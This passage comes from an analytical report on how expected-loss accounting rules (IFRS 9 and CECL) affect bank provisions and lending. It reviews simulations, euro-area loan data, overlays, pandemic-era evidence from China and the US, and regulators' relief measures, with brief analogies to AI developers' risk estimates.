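| Fall in total lending between expansions and contractions | 6.9% | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Average lending compared with the incurred-loss rule | – | 0.9% lower | 13.5% lower |
| Bank failures per year, on average | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Bank failures per year in contractions | 2.5% | 2.6% | 1.9% |

Both expected-loss rules make lending more procyclical. In the first year of a contraction, provisions rise twice as much as under the incurred-loss rule. But lending falls mostly because it is less profitable in a recession under any accounting rule, and IFRS 9 adds only half a percentage point to the fall.

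IFRS 9 and CECL widen it for different reasons. Under IFRS 9, many loans move to stage 2 at once, so the bank is more likely to run short of capital and have to turn down loans it wants to make. Under CECL, the bank usually has enough capital, but every new loan needs a large provision on the first day, which makes lending less attractive, especially in a contraction. These provisions also make the bank safer, because it has more capital behind each loan before the contraction starts.

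The IFRS 9 results are mild partly because, even before IFRS 9, large banks that use their own risk models had to hold capital against a year's expected losses, even if the accounting rule didn't let them make a provision. In the model, IFRS 9 roughly doubles provisions in an expansion, from 1.3% to 2.5% of loans, but the total capital a bank needs for provisions and capital requirements rises only from 14.3% to 14.7%.

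The 13.5% fall under CECL is less certain than it looks because the model covers only one bank with five-year company loans and does not track whether its borrowers turn to other lenders. Abad and colleagues warn against applying their figures to banks with other kinds of loans.

*Still “Too Much, Too Late”*, by Goncharenko and Rauf, also models a bank that cannot foresee the turn of the cycle, and it reports a larger effect for IFRS 9. In a contraction, the bank makes 7.1% fewer new loans under IFRS 9 than under the incurred-loss rule, and 5.9% fewer under CECL. IFRS 9 also raises the failure rate in contractions from 1.7% to 2.2%, while CECL lowers it to 1.5%.

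The two models thus differ on which expected-loss rule is worse for lending in a downturn, probably in large part because their banks hold different amounts of spare capital. Goncharenko and Rauf's bank never chooses to hold more capital than it must, so any rise in provisions quickly reduces its lending, and the larger reserves under CECL help it. The bank in the model by Abad and colleagues usually has capital to spare, so the sudden jump in provisions under IFRS 9 affects it less and the cost of CECL's larger reserves affects it more.

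### What a countercyclical buffer can and cannot fix

Regulators can reduce the accounting rule's effect on lending without changing the rule. A countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that banks build up in good times and may use in bad ones. It has the same purpose as the Spanish fund, but it is part of capital regulation rather than the accounts.

Abad and colleagues tested a buffer equal to 1% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. The bank builds it up from the second year of an expansion, and regulators release it in full as soon as a contraction begins. Adding this buffer to the existing requirements narrows the gap in lending between expansions and contractions by about two percentage points under all three rules. Under IFRS 9, the gap falls from 7.4% to 5.3%, which is smaller than the gap under the incurred-loss rule without a buffer.

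However, average lending also falls, by about 5% under IFRS 9 and 9% under CECL. Lending is lower even in contractions, when the bank no longer has to hold the buffer, because the bank knows it will have to rebuild the buffer later. The gap between lending in good and bad times narrows because lending falls more in good times. The buffer makes the bank less likely to fail and supports new lending when loan losses are extreme.

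Regulators could instead introduce the buffer and permanently cut other requirements by the same amount. Average lending then rises by 1.8% under IFRS 9 and 3.8% under CECL, and the gap still narrows. But the bank enters a contraction with no more capital than before and may run it down further, so the failure rate in contractions rises by 0.7 and 0.5 percentage points respectively. In the model, regulators can make lending steadier only by accepting less lending or more bank failures.

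Goncharenko and Rauf also found that a buffer does not fully offset the effect of the new rules. With a 1.5% buffer, their simulated bank still makes about 3.5% fewer new loans in a contraction under IFRS 9 than it would under the incurred-loss rule with no buffer. A 2.5% buffer removes most of the effect on the cycle, at least for CECL, but reduces average lending by 3% to 4%.

### Simulations in which the new rules dampen the cycle

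Other researchers have found the opposite. In 2021 the Basel Committee reviewed more than 90 papers on provisions, of which only five compared the cyclical effects of expected-loss rules with those of the old rule. Two of these, including an earlier version of the model by Abad and colleagues, suggested that expected-loss rules are more procyclical, and the other three suggested that they are less so. All five were still working papers, and none examined the resulting effects on the wider economy.

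Buesa and colleagues simulated a portfolio of 20-year Italian mortgages from 2006 to 2018. Under IFRS 9 the bank recognised losses about a year before borrowers defaulted, while under the incurred-loss rule it recognised them well after default. CECL did better still, because it makes a bank provision for a loan's lifetime losses as soon as it lends. Banks make most of their new loans in a boom, so the largest charges come when profits are high. CECL also requires a much larger stock of provisions, between 1.5% and 2.5% of loans compared with about 0.25% under IFRS 9.

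The IFRS 9 cliff almost disappears in the simulation by Buesa and colleagues because of how it treats stage 2. Loans enter stage 2 only if they are about to default, and they leave it within a quarter. In the model by Abad and colleagues, loans stay in stage 2 for at least a year and often much longer. Stage 2 loans make up 14% of that model's portfolio in an expansion and 19% in a contraction. This treatment is more realistic, since many borrowers weaken without defaulting. Buesa and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation gives only a lower bound for the effect of stage 2.

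They also assume that lending does not depend on the accounting rule. This makes the rules easier to compare but excludes the main danger, that higher provisions cause banks to lend less. They measure procyclicality as a correlation between a bank's charges and either GDP or the bank's realised losses. The Basel Committee review points out that such a correlation is often unavoidable, because more borrowers default in a recession. It becomes a problem for regulators if it leads banks to stop lending to borrowers who could repay.

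Fatouh and Giansante's simulation of 405 British banks has the same limitation, because its banks never fail or ration their lending. But it models forecasts more carefully. Its banks use 15 forecasting methods, and in downturns more banks become pessimistic and rely on recent data. The simulation also separates two effects of earlier provisioning, the reduction in later write-offs and the change in new provisions. For example, if earlier provisions reduce a bank's later write-offs by £50 million and its new provisions rise by only £30 million, its profit is £20 million higher than under the old rule. If new provisions rise by £60 million, its profit is £10 million lower.

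Which effect is larger depends on how volatile the economy is. When Fatouh and Giansante left out the years with the most extreme growth, both expected-loss rules made banks' capital less dependent on the economic cycle. The correlation between GDP growth and the leverage ratio, a simple measure of capital relative to total exposure, was 41% under the incurred-loss rule, 28% under IFRS 9 and 19% under CECL. With the extreme years included, the correlations were 42%, 40% and 50% respectively. CECL did worst in this case because lifetime losses on every loan swing widely between a boom and a deep recession. IFRS 9 did only slightly better than the incurred-loss rule.

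### How early banks see a downturn coming

The simulations differ most in their assumptions about how well banks can forecast. Under an expected-loss rule, a bank that foresees a recession two years ahead deducts the losses from the profits of good years. A bank that notices the recession only when it begins has to immediately deduct all the losses it now expects, before most of the borrowers have defaulted. Under the incurred-loss rule, it would have spread the same losses over the following years.

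Buesa and colleagues gave their simulated banks a lot of foresight. In one version the bank knows all future losses exactly, and in the others it knows the next year's losses. The results for CECL depend on how far ahead the bank can see. With perfect foresight, the charges a bank takes under CECL have almost no correlation (−1%) with the losses it realises in the same quarter. If the bank can see only one year ahead and then assumes that losses will return to the average of the previous five years, the correlation is 52%, the same as for IFRS 9. Measured against GDP in the same quarter, CECL with limited foresight looks more procyclical than IFRS 9. A further test allowed only small errors in the one-year forecast, with the estimated default rate never less than 75% of the true one.

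The studies in the Basel Committee review divide in a similar way. Chae and colleagues applied CECL to Californian mortgages and found that a bank with perfect knowledge of house prices over the next two years would have built up its provisions before the worst of the crisis. A bank that always expected house prices to keep growing would have built them up later, but still earlier than under the incurred-loss rule. Loudis and Ranish gave banks "intermediate" foresight, based on investors' loss expectations as inferred from bank share prices, and found CECL slightly less procyclical than the incurred-loss rule.

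Covas and Nelson instead forecast the economy with a statistical model that used only past data. Its forecasts were too optimistic at the start of a recession and too pessimistic during the recovery. Under CECL, banks relying on it would have made very large provisions in late 2008. The model forecast at least as well as a survey of professional forecasters. This supports the more pessimistic simulations, since banks are unlikely to predict turning points much better than professional forecasters. The result also depends on the assumption that banks would do nothing to prepare until late 2008, and Loudis and Ranish attribute much of the disagreement to this assumption.

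A short warning of losses may not be enough to make lending less procyclical. Goncharenko and Rauf tried a version of their model in which loan losses rise only a year after a contraction begins, so the bank knows about them in advance. Lending was nevertheless more procyclical under the expected-loss rules, because the bank learned of the losses after the contraction had started and increased its provisions then. To smooth lending, it would have had to provision during the expansion, as Spanish banks did without making their own forecasts.

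A risk-model trigger for AI could have the same problem. If a developer's estimate of harm rises only after attackers start using a new ability, the trigger will fire only slightly earlier than an incident trigger would, and it may require many safeguards at once.

The pessimistic models make more realistic assumptions about forecasting, and they let the bank change its lending in response to the rule. But they probably exaggerate how much the new rule differs from the old one. Abad and colleagues interpret the old incurred-loss rule narrowly, so the bank in their model provisions only for loans that have defaulted. Buesa and colleagues note that IAS 39 also let banks use statistics to estimate losses that had already occurred but had not yet been traced to particular loans. Some banks therefore provisioned earlier than the bank in the model does.

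Banks can calculate very different provisions from the same economic forecast, because both standards let them choose the modelling technique. Breeden (2018), which the Basel Committee review also discusses, tested a wide range of expected-loss models and found that the modelling technique affected procyclicality more than the economic scenario did. Some of the models would have raised provisions before the crisis of 2007–2009, and others only after the recession had begun.

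## Euro-area loans since 2018: how banks use their discretion

The simulated banks report their best forecasts, but real banks can choose forecasts that suit them. IFRS 9 has applied since 2018, so researchers can now check how banks use this discretion. The most detailed evidence comes from the euro area's register of company loans.

### The same borrower under two sets of rules

*Same same but different* (Behn and Couaillier, 2023) uses about 30 million quarterly observations of loans from 1,721 banks, from the third quarter of 2018 to the end of 2022. The EU requires listed companies to use IFRS 9 for their consolidated accounts, but many smaller banks and subsidiaries still follow older national rules, which mostly work like the incurred-loss rule. A firm that borrows from two banks may therefore have one loan under each set of rules. Comparing the two loans in the same quarter rules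 out differences between borrowers as an explanation, as in the Spanish lending study. Differences in collateral or between the banks could still matter, so the researchers adjusted for the features of each loan and bank. They also repeated the comparison using 207 similar banks from each group.

Provisions, as a share of the loan, were about 0.5 percentage points higher under IFRS 9, a large gap given that the average provision in the sample was 4.3%. This main estimate is statistically weak, but the estimate was 0.6 points for the matched banks and 3.6 points for the few banks that used both sets of rules extensively. IFRS 9 fairly clearly raises provisions, but the size of the increase is much less clear.

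The national rules are also an imperfect substitute for the old international standard, because some of them let banks look ahead to a degree. This may partly explain any similarity between loans under the two sets of rules.

### Most provisions still come at default

Under IFRS 9, provisions should build up as a borrower weakens. Behn and Couaillier found that they do, but only slightly. Banks still made most of their provisions when the borrower defaulted or shortly afterwards, much as they did under the national rules.

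At the average rates in the study, a bank's provision on a €100,000 loan is €1,000 in the quarter before it moves the loan to stage 2 and €3,800 in the quarter after. This increase is fairly small, less than half as large as in the model by Abad and colleagues. If the borrower is heading for default, the provision reaches about €8,500 just before default. It then jumps again at default, as it did under the old rules.

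Many loans don't reach stage 2 in time before they default. Two quarters before default, about half of the IFRS 9 loans were still in stage 1, the category for sound loans, and one quarter before default about 35% were. The 30-day backstop can't catch all of these. A borrower who first misses a payment in the last days of March can be in default by the end of June, but at the end of March the payment is only a few days late, so only a forecast could have moved the loan to stage 2 by then.

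Behn and Couaillier conclude that banks are either unwilling or unable to spot the rise in risk early enough. Some of these defaults were surely unforeseeable, since a firm can lose its largest customer overnight. Stage 1 also contains 79% of the IFRS 9 loans in the data, so even a very low default rate there produces many defaults. We can infer from the 35% figure that stage 2 is an unreliable warning, but not that banks hid what they knew.

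After a firm defaulted, provisions on its IFRS 9 loans were for a time lower than provisions on its loans under national rules. This is harder to attribute to poor foresight, because the default had already happened. The pattern persisted when the researchers excluded loans that defaulted in the early months of the pandemic. The researchers think it reflects banks' reluctance to recognise losses and the greater freedom IFRS 9 gives banks to estimate how much they will recover.

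### Provisioning as much as the bank can afford

If reluctance is part of the explanation, it should be strongest at banks with little capital to spare. When two banks lent to the same firm in the same quarter and one had 5.8 percentage points more capital headroom (one standard deviation in the sample), its provision was about 0.48 points higher. Behn and Couaillier describe this as provisioning "as much as you can afford".

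The difference comes mainly from bad loans. Headroom had no clear effect on provisions in stage 1. Each extra point of headroom was associated with 0.18 points more in provisions in stage 2 and 0.53 points more in stage 3, where loans are already impaired.

A bank that wants to keep its provisions low can leave a loan in stage 1, or move it to stage 2 and estimate a small loss. Banks with little headroom did both, but the low loss estimates had the larger effect. In the quarter before default, 65.2% of loans were in stage 2 at banks with above-median headroom, compared with 63.4% at the other banks, a small difference. Comparisons of loans to the same firm show a similar pattern.

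Some of this may be because cautious managers hold more capital and also make larger provisions, without either causing the other. But a cautious manager should be cautious under any accounting rule. Among the banks that used both sets of rules extensively, those with more headroom made larger provisions on their IFRS 9 loans but not on their other loans. This is the best evidence against the caution explanation, though it comes from a small part of the data and the estimate is imprecise.

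The results around default also suggest that IFRS 9 gave banks more discretion. For IFRS 9 loans, banks with 5.8 points more headroom had provisions 2.8 points higher in the quarter of default. For loans under national rules, headroom made little difference to provisions until after default. But across all loans in the sample, headroom had about the same effect under both sets of rules, so discretion was not new in 2018. This fits what Bischof and colleagues found for US banks in the financial crisis.

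*IFRS 9 Impairment Provisioning Determinants*, a master's thesis (Puuska, 2025), used public data on 127 European banks up to mid-2024 and found no sign that banks with less capital make smaller provisions. It applied the method of Novotny-Farkas and colleagues (2024), who did find such a pattern in data ending in 2022. The thesis covers a longer period than the loan register study, but it compares whole banks rather than loans to the same borrower, and weaker banks often have worse loans. In 2018, 5.2% of loans at banks with below-median headroom were non-performing, against 3.0% at the others, so a weak bank could report larger provisions than a strong one and still have provisions that were too small. Puuska controlled for credit risk, but only with figures for each bank as a whole, so the loan register study deserves more weight. Both studies found that provisions rise sharply only once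 loans stop performing.

Banks have used their own models in the same way to reduce capital requirements. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a large bank can use its own estimates of default risk to calculate how much capital it must hold, so a lower estimate lets it hold less. Behn and Couaillier cite studies as evidence that banks exploited this freedom, including *The limits of model-based regulation* (2022), by Behn, Haselmann and Vig. Capital rules and accounting rules have different purposes, but under both the bank supplies the estimate and bears the cost if it is high.

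### Two shocks and a muted response

The pandemic was the first large test. Between the first quarter of 2020 and the second quarter of 2021, the share of IFRS 9 loans in stage 2 rose from 9.2% to 13.7%, although defaults did not rise materially. Behn and Couaillier worked out roughly what this cost a typical bank:

- The bank moves 4.5% of its company loans to stage 2, and provisions on those loans rise by 2.8 percentage points.
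- Company loans make up 40% of its assets, so its capital falls by 0.028 × 0.045 × 0.4, or about 0.05% of total assets.
- Regulators measure capital against risk-weighted assets, which are about 35% of total assets, so the capital ratio falls by about 0.14 percentage points.

Banks spread this over six quarters. Even if three times as many loans had moved, the capital ratio would have fallen by 0.42 points, less than the 0.7 points by which the authorities had immediately lowered capital requirements. A second calculation used the whole difference between the two sets of rules. By mid-2021, provisions had risen by 0.4 points more on IFRS 9 loans than on comparable loans under national rules. If that difference applied to all of a bank's company loans, its capital ratio would fall by about 0.46 points.

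Headroom mattered here too. Banks with 5.8 points more headroom raised their provisions by an extra 0.3 points during the pandemic. Their odds of moving a given loan to stage 2 were also 27.5% higher, which would raise a 50% chance to 56%.

Governments guaranteed many loans during the pandemic, and supervisors encouraged banks to avoid sharp increases in provisions, so these figures are weak evidence of how IFRS 9 would work without such support. The rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 is a better test, because that support had largely ended. Provisions for the average loan changed by about the same amount under IFRS 9 and national rules, but banks using IFRS 9 distinguished more between borrowers, as an expected-loss rule should lead them to do. By the end of 2022, an extra 10 points on an index of an industry's dependence on energy was associated with a provision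 increase about 0.3 percentage points larger under IFRS 9 than under national rules.

Banks with more headroom again raised their provisions by more. *IFRS 9, accounting discretion and provisioning behaviour around credit events* (Behn and Couaillier, 2023), an earlier summary of the research, reported that banks with less headroom had concentrated their increases on the most exposed firms. The full study found no clear difference of this kind.

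Behn and Couaillier conclude from both shocks that fears about the procyclicality of IFRS 9 "may have been exaggerated". Provisions did not surge early in either shock, partly because banks moved loans to stage 2 at different times and partly because the move itself raised provisions only slightly. But neither shock caused a wave of defaults. If most provisions still come at default, a recession with many defaults would reduce banks' capital late and sharply, as happened under the old rule.

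A bank that puts off provisions when its capital is short can more easily keep lending. The delay does little harm if the economy recovers quickly. Otherwise, the bank enters the worst part of the recession with too few provisions, and investors and supervisors learn of the shortfall late. Behn and Couaillier did not measure lending and leave open which effect is larger.

### Overlays: when the model has never seen the risk

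Default models learn from past loans, so they are of little use for a risk that is missing from the data. Banks deal with this through overlays, manual adjustments that they make after running the model. (A bank can also change the model's inputs, which supervisors call an in-model adjustment.)

Suppose the small bank has 1,000 company loans of $100,000 each, 100 of them to firms that use a lot of gas. The price of gas doubles. The model's data include no comparable episode, so its estimate of the chance of default stays at 2%, which gives an expected loss of $100,000 on these 100 loans. The bank's credit officers recalculate each firm's profits at the new gas price and conclude that the chance is closer to 10%. The expected loss is then $500,000, so the bank adds an overlay of $400,000. It should also consider moving the loans to stage 2, because the risk of default is now five times as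 high.

Another bank has had an excellent year. It adds $400,000 for "uncertainty" without saying which borrowers are in danger, then releases the money two years later when profits are poor. The first bank's accounts show the same amount, so an outsider who sees only the total cannot tell a correction from a reserve for smoothing profits.

The European Central Bank (ECB) report *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) reviews how 51 large banks account for novel risks in their loan-loss provisions. The ECB first questioned them in late 2022 about risks such as energy supply, inflation and geopolitics, and repeated the exercise with figures for the end of 2023. Overlays made up roughly a quarter of provisions on performing loans (stages 1 and 2) and showed no downward trend. The ECB does not object to this, because it considers a well-founded overlay better than a statistical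 model with too little data, and ignoring a new risk the worst option.

It also found signs that banks use overlays to manage their earnings. Banks with higher profits before provisions had larger overlays, but their model-based provisions showed no such relationship. Riskier lending could explain some of this, since it earns more interest and may also need larger overlays, but it should then have raised model-based provisions too. The comparison covers 51 banks on a single date, so it can't show which overlays were unjustified.

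How a bank sets its overlay is more informative than the amount. The better banks in the review recalculated borrowers' finances under higher interest rates, or simulated further falls in property values. Others applied one broad overlay to many different risks, and a third of the banks still relied too heavily on subjective judgement. Some assumed that a new risk would show up in their GDP forecasts, but the ECB points out that a trade war might bankrupt exporters without reducing GDP.

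A bank that uses an overlay to set aside money because some borrowers have become riskier should also reassess whether their loans belong in stage 1. At the end of 2023, only 49% of the banks did this even partly. Those that did not had lower provisions relative to their loans and fewer loans in stage 2. The ECB notes that banks have an incentive not to improve their methods, because gathering more information about possible losses tends to increase provisions.

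Supervisory pressure had some effect. After the ECB sent banks individual recommendations, the share of banks that made provisions for climate and environmental risks rose from 16% in the first review to 55% in the second. But the ECB rated the governance of overlays as satisfactory at only 30 banks.

An AI developer's estimate of the chance of a catastrophic attack would be almost entirely an overlay, so the same questions apply: which threat it covers, how the company reached the number, and whether the company uses it in other decisions.

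More recent figures suggest that banks now rely less on overlays. *Financial reporting of European banks* (2026), by the audit firm Forvis Mazars, reports that overlays made up 9% of all loan-loss allowances at the end of 2025, down from 12% two years earlier. The ECB's figure of a quarter is much higher largely because it excludes provisions on defaulted loans, which are large and contain fewer overlays. In *European banks show credit risk stability amid persistent uncertainty* (2026), which describes the sample of 26 banking groups, the firm interprets the decline as a gradual return to normal after the pandemic.

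The decline may not last. According to the European Banking Authority's (EBA) *Risk Assessment Report* (2026), some banks appeared to increase their overlays in the first quarter of 2026, as the war in Iran pushed up energy prices, though part of the increase may have been seasonal. At the end of 2025, 10.5% of loans to households and companies were in Stage 2. Capital headroom averaged close to 5 percentage points, so most banks probably had little need to keep provisions low, but the EBA found wide differences between banks.

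### What investors learn from the new provisions

Expected-loss provisions can partly reflect management discretion and still be more informative than incurred-loss provisions. In *Switching from Incurred to Expected Loan Loss Provisioning*, Ormazabal, López-Espinosa and Sakasai found that they better predicted a bank's future risk in a study of systemically important banks from 74 countries. This is plausible even if banks bias their estimates, because a biased forecast can still rank borrowers roughly by risk before a loss event, which a strict incurred-loss rule cannot do. The response to the energy shock is an example.

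When banks first disclosed how much the new rule would add to their provisions, those that reported a larger increase had lower share returns and a larger rise in the cost of insuring their debt against default. These market reactions were strongest when credit conditions were getting worse. Ormazabal and colleagues take this as evidence that the switch gave investors new information about risk. But investors may have been reacting partly to the reduction in capital that larger provisions cause, which would matter to them even if they had learned nothing about the banks' loans.

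The study's findings on lending are less encouraging. As credit conditions worsened, the switch to expected losses led banks to increase provisions and reduce credit. Behn and Couaillier considered this procyclical effect exaggerated, but their evidence concerns the size of provisions and capital. Even a modest fall in capital could make a cautious bank lend less.

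## The pandemic: expected-loss rules meet a shock nobody forecast

When COVID-19 hit in early 2020, banks suddenly expected large losses that they could not have foreseen or provisioned for in the preceding good years, much like the simulated banks that learn of a contraction only when it begins. An incurred-loss rule required much smaller provisions at first because few borrowers had defaulted yet. Some banks in China and the US used an expected-loss rule while others still used an incurred-loss rule, so researchers could compare how much each group lent.

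### Chinese firms that borrowed from both kinds of bank

Chen and Huang (2026), in *When Forward-Looking Accounting Meets an Unexpected Crisis*, chose to study Chinese banks for two reasons. First, listed banks had to switch to an expected-loss rule by 2018 or 2019 while unlisted banks stayed on the old one, so no bank chose its rule in response to the pandemic. Second, unlike in the US and Europe, the government did not send large amounts of stimulus money to firms through the banks.

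The study used loan records from one province between January 2018 and December 2021, with more than 540,000 monthly observations, each covering a firm and one of its banks. Like the Spanish lending study, it compared loans from the two kinds of bank to the same firm in the same month. It also compared each firm's dealings with each bank before and after the outbreak, because any lasting difference between the two banks should have been visible beforehand too.

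After the outbreak, expected-loss banks became less likely than other banks to make new loans. When they did lend, their loan amounts fell by 1.7% to 3.2% more than other banks' did, depending on the statistical model. Their interest spreads also rose by about 3.3% more, enough to raise a spread of 2 percentage points to about 2.07. The expected-loss banks had lower default rates and cut back most on risky borrowers, so some of the missing credit would probably have gone to firms that could not repay it.

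Firms did not fully replace the missing loans. When a firm depended one standard deviation more on expected-loss banks, its total bank loans and its assets each fell by 3.0% and its revenue fell by 3.3%. These effects lasted all eight quarters that Chen and Huang observed. They estimate that China's 59 listed banks would have lent 4.37 trillion yuan more under the old rule, about 1.4% of all financing outstanding in the country at the end of 2021. The estimate is rough because it extends results from one province to the whole country.

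One objection is that listed and unlisted banks are very different. According to SPG Ratings China (2020), the 30 or so Chinese banks listed in Hong Kong held about 68% of the commercial banking sector's assets. Large banks have better risk controls and regulators watch them more closely, so they might have pulled back from risky firms under any accounting rule.

Chen and Huang reply that lending fell most at the expected-loss banks whose loss allowances grew fastest. Most of the effect came from provisions on loans that had not defaulted, where the two rules differ most. The results also held when they matched similar borrowers. They accept that these tests cannot rule out every difference between the banks.

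The reply answers only part of the objection, because an unusually pessimistic bank might raise its provisions and lend less under either rule. The gap in lending also lasted for two years, well past the acute phase of the pandemic in China. This is a little surprising, since a sudden rise in provisions should matter less once the outlook improves. Part of the gap may therefore come from some other change at the listed banks.

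### American banks in the second quarter of 2020

CECL took effect for most large and mid-sized US banks on 1 January 2020, weeks before the recession. Most smaller and private banks could wait until 2023. *The Effect of the Current Expected Credit Loss Approach on Banks' Lending* (Chen, Dou and colleagues, 2025) found that during the recession, banks that had adopted CECL raised their provisions and reduced their loan growth more than other banks did.

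They explain this with two opposing effects. Under CECL, a bank counts losses over more years, so its provisions rise further when the outlook worsens (the horizon effect). But it has also provisioned for more of the loss before a loan goes bad, so it adds less when that happens (the preemption effect). Suppose the estimated chance of default on the small bank's $100,000 loan from the earlier examples rises from 2% to 6% a year. The bank must add $7,620 under CECL, but only $1,923 if it provisions for one year, as US banks often did for mortgages and consumer loans under the old rule. If the borrower instead defaults and the bank loses $50,000, the bank adds $3,322 less under CECL because its initial provision was larger. In the spring of 2020 the outlook had worsened for almost every loan but few borrowers had defaulted, so the horizon effect was much larger.

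In the second quarter of 2020, loans grew by 2.0 percentage points less at 155 banks that had adopted CECL than at 150 that had not, according to a 2024 presentation of the study by Chen, Dou and colleagues. This is a large difference, since average growth across the sample was 1.6% a quarter. The CECL banks were mostly listed and the others mostly private, so the researchers also compared 36 pairs of similar listed banks with assets below $10 billion and found a gap of 2.3 points. Loan growth was a further 2.1 points lower at CECL banks with little capital. This fits the explanation that provisions reduce lending by using up capital, but the result is statistically weak.

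The study also found that in May 2020 the unemployment rate was about 0.7 percentage points higher in a county where CECL banks held all the deposits than in an otherwise similar county where they held none. By December the difference had shrunk to 0.2 points. Counties with more CECL banks may have differed in other ways, such as having more large cities, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between banks.

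*New Accounting Framework Faces Its First Test*, by Federal Reserve economists (Loudis, Pechenik and colleagues, 2021), found a much smaller effect on lending, though it also found that provisions responded strongly. Adopting CECL immediately raised banks' allowances by 37%. In the first half of 2020, those allowances grew by a further 76% of their end-2019 level, compared with 32% at other banks. But of the five types of loan the study examined, only a mixed group of consumer loans grew significantly more slowly at CECL banks, and growth in those loans had already followed a different trend before 2020.

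A short, sharp fall in lending would produce both studies' results. Chen and colleagues measured only the recession quarter, when growth in commercial loans, which account for most of the contraction, was 2.5 points lower at CECL banks. Loudis and colleagues averaged the effect over the six quarters to mid-2021. If CECL had no effect in the other five quarters, the average would be about 0.4 points. Their estimate is 0.5 points, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

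Government support makes the US evidence harder to interpret. The Paycheck Protection Program backed a very large volume of small-business loans, and banks that made many of these loans grew faster regardless of their accounting rule. Chen and colleagues adjusted for this lending, but they could not observe how CECL banks would have behaved in a recession with less government support.

CECL may also have affected lending before it took effect. Yang (2025), in *How Does Loan Loss Accounting Influence Bank Lending?*, found that after the standard-setter approved CECL in 2016, banks short of capital slowed their lending and sold more of their new mortgages soon after making them. Yang's explanation is that earlier provisions make each loan tie up more capital. *The Anticipatory Real Effects of Accounting Standard Change* also found slower loan growth at banks with low reserves before CECL took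 effect, but attributes it to better information about borrowers. These banks' loans became riskier but also more profitable, which a simple shortage of capital would not explain. If banks had already cut back by 2020, a comparison that starts just before the pandemic misses part of the rule's effect.

Better information may also have brought benefits. *CECL Standard and Banks Information Production* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that provisions at CECL banks better reflected future local economic conditions and that these banks had fewer defaults, as in China. Their lending also became less sensitive to economic uncertainty, which is hard to reconcile with the rule making banks cut lending whenever the outlook worsens.

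### A countercyclical result in the euro area

Hansen, Charifzadeh and Herberger (2024), in *The impact of IFRS 9 on the cyclicality of loan loss provisions*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the international standard. They examined how annual provisions at 51 large banks in 12 euro-area countries varied with economic growth in each bank's country from 2015 to 2021. Provisions are usually procyclical, meaning they rise when growth falls. They found no robust evidence that IFRS 9 had weakened this pattern before the pandemic, but in 2020 the pattern reversed and provisions became countercyclical.

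The statistical model compares countries within the same year. It removes any change common to all banks, including the general jump in provisions when the pandemic began, so the result does not mean that banks made smaller provisions in 2020 than in 2019. Suppose output fell by 4% in one country and by 10% in another, and banks raised their provisions by more in the first. The model would count this as countercyclical, even if provisions had at least doubled in both.

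Hansen and colleagues suggest that the result reflects more prudent provisioning under IFRS 9. It could equally reflect larger government guarantees in the countries that suffered most, or banks there that could not afford large provisions. The result is also significant only at the 10% level, and it disappears when Hansen and colleagues treat 2020 and 2021 as a single crisis. They also discuss Pastiranová and Witzany (2022), who found that provisions remained procyclical under IFRS 9 in a wider group of EU countries.

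The euro-area result is therefore compatible with the Chinese and US findings. Hansen and colleagues measured provisions, not lending, and had no banks still using the old rule in 2020 for comparison. Provisions can be lower than expected in the hardest-hit countries while banks using an expected-loss rule still lend less than they would have under the old rule.

There is fairly good evidence that expected-loss rules reduced lending when the pandemic struck. The Chinese study is the strongest evidence because it compares loans to the same firm. How long the effect lasts is much less certain. The US evidence is consistent with an effect lasting a single quarter, while the Chinese evidence suggests at least two years.

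### What the authorities did when the rule began to bite

The CARES Act, the main US pandemic relief law, allowed banks not to comply with the CECL rule from 27 March 2020 until the national emergency ended or 31 December 2020, whichever came first. In December 2020, Congress moved the 31 December deadline to 1 January 2022, as the U.S. Code records. Community Banking Connections' *CECL and the CARES Act* reports that the chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission said banks using the option could still state that their accounts followed US accounting rules.

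Few large banks used the option to delay CECL. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 36 of the 182 listed banks due to adopt it in January 2020 chose to delay. Far more banks used a separate rule that let them exclude an estimate of CECL's effect from their regulatory capital for two years and then phase it in over three. Loudis and colleagues report that 144 of 178 CECL banks did so, and that this roughly cancelled CECL's effect on the banks' combined capital.

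The Basel Committee's *Measures to reflect the impact of Covid-19* (2020) allowed similar relief elsewhere. For 2020 and 2021, countries could let banks add up to 100% of the extra provisions caused by the new accounting rule back to their capital, and then phase out the relief over three years. A bank that had to set aside an extra $1 million because of the rule could report the full loss to investors and still count the $1 million towards its capital requirement.

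The Committee also told banks not to apply IFRS 9 "mechanistically". A payment holiday, for example, should not automatically move a loan to lifetime provisions. Banks could also exclude payment holidays when counting how many days late a loan was for capital purposes. This was reasonable, since a borrower who has permission not to pay isn't late. But it meant that banks could no longer use late payments, their most objective trigger, to tell which of these borrowers were in trouble, at a time when their forecasts were least reliable.

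In Europe, the ECB gave banks detailed advice on those forecasts. *IFRS 9 in the context of the coronavirus (COVID-19) pandemic* (Enria, 2020), a letter of 1 April from the chair of its supervisory board, told banks to avoid "excessively procyclical assumptions" and to rely on long-term averages where they had no reliable forecast. The ECB would not object if a bank assumed that the economy would rebound within the year. It recommended starting from its own March projections, although these predated the lockdowns and banks had to adjust them by judgement.

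Such assumptions greatly affect provisions. In the ECB's data on banks' models, a 3% fall in GDP tripled the estimated probability of default on average. In the earlier example, tripling that probability from 2% to 6% a year and moving the loan to stage 2 raised the provision on a $100,000 loan from $962 to $11,904. On the small bank's 1,000 loans, the increase would be $10.9 million, more than its entire capital. If the bank instead assumes that the probability returns to 2% after one bad year, the provision is $6,072 per loan and the increase is $5.1 million, less than half as much.

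By the end of the year the ECB was worried that some banks had gone too far. *Identification and measurement of credit risk in the context of the coronavirus* (Enria, 2020), a letter of 4 December, describes banks that took a "wait and see" approach when late payments stopped being a reliable signal of credit risk, used biased forecasts, or raised the probability of default at which a loan moved to stage 2. The ECB told banks not to relax these thresholds when their loans deteriorated, and not to decide in advance how many loans should be in stage 2. It also said that the April guidance had never relaxed the accounting requirements.

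### Sensible flexibility or an abandoned commitment

The case for flexibility is that the forecasts of early 2020 were poor and mostly too pessimistic. In the year to June 2021, US banks using CECL released about two-thirds of the allowances they had added in the first half of 2020. Cutting lending to protect capital against losses that never occurred would have harmed borrowers for little benefit. But heavy government spending prevented many of those losses, so the forecasts might have proved about right without it.

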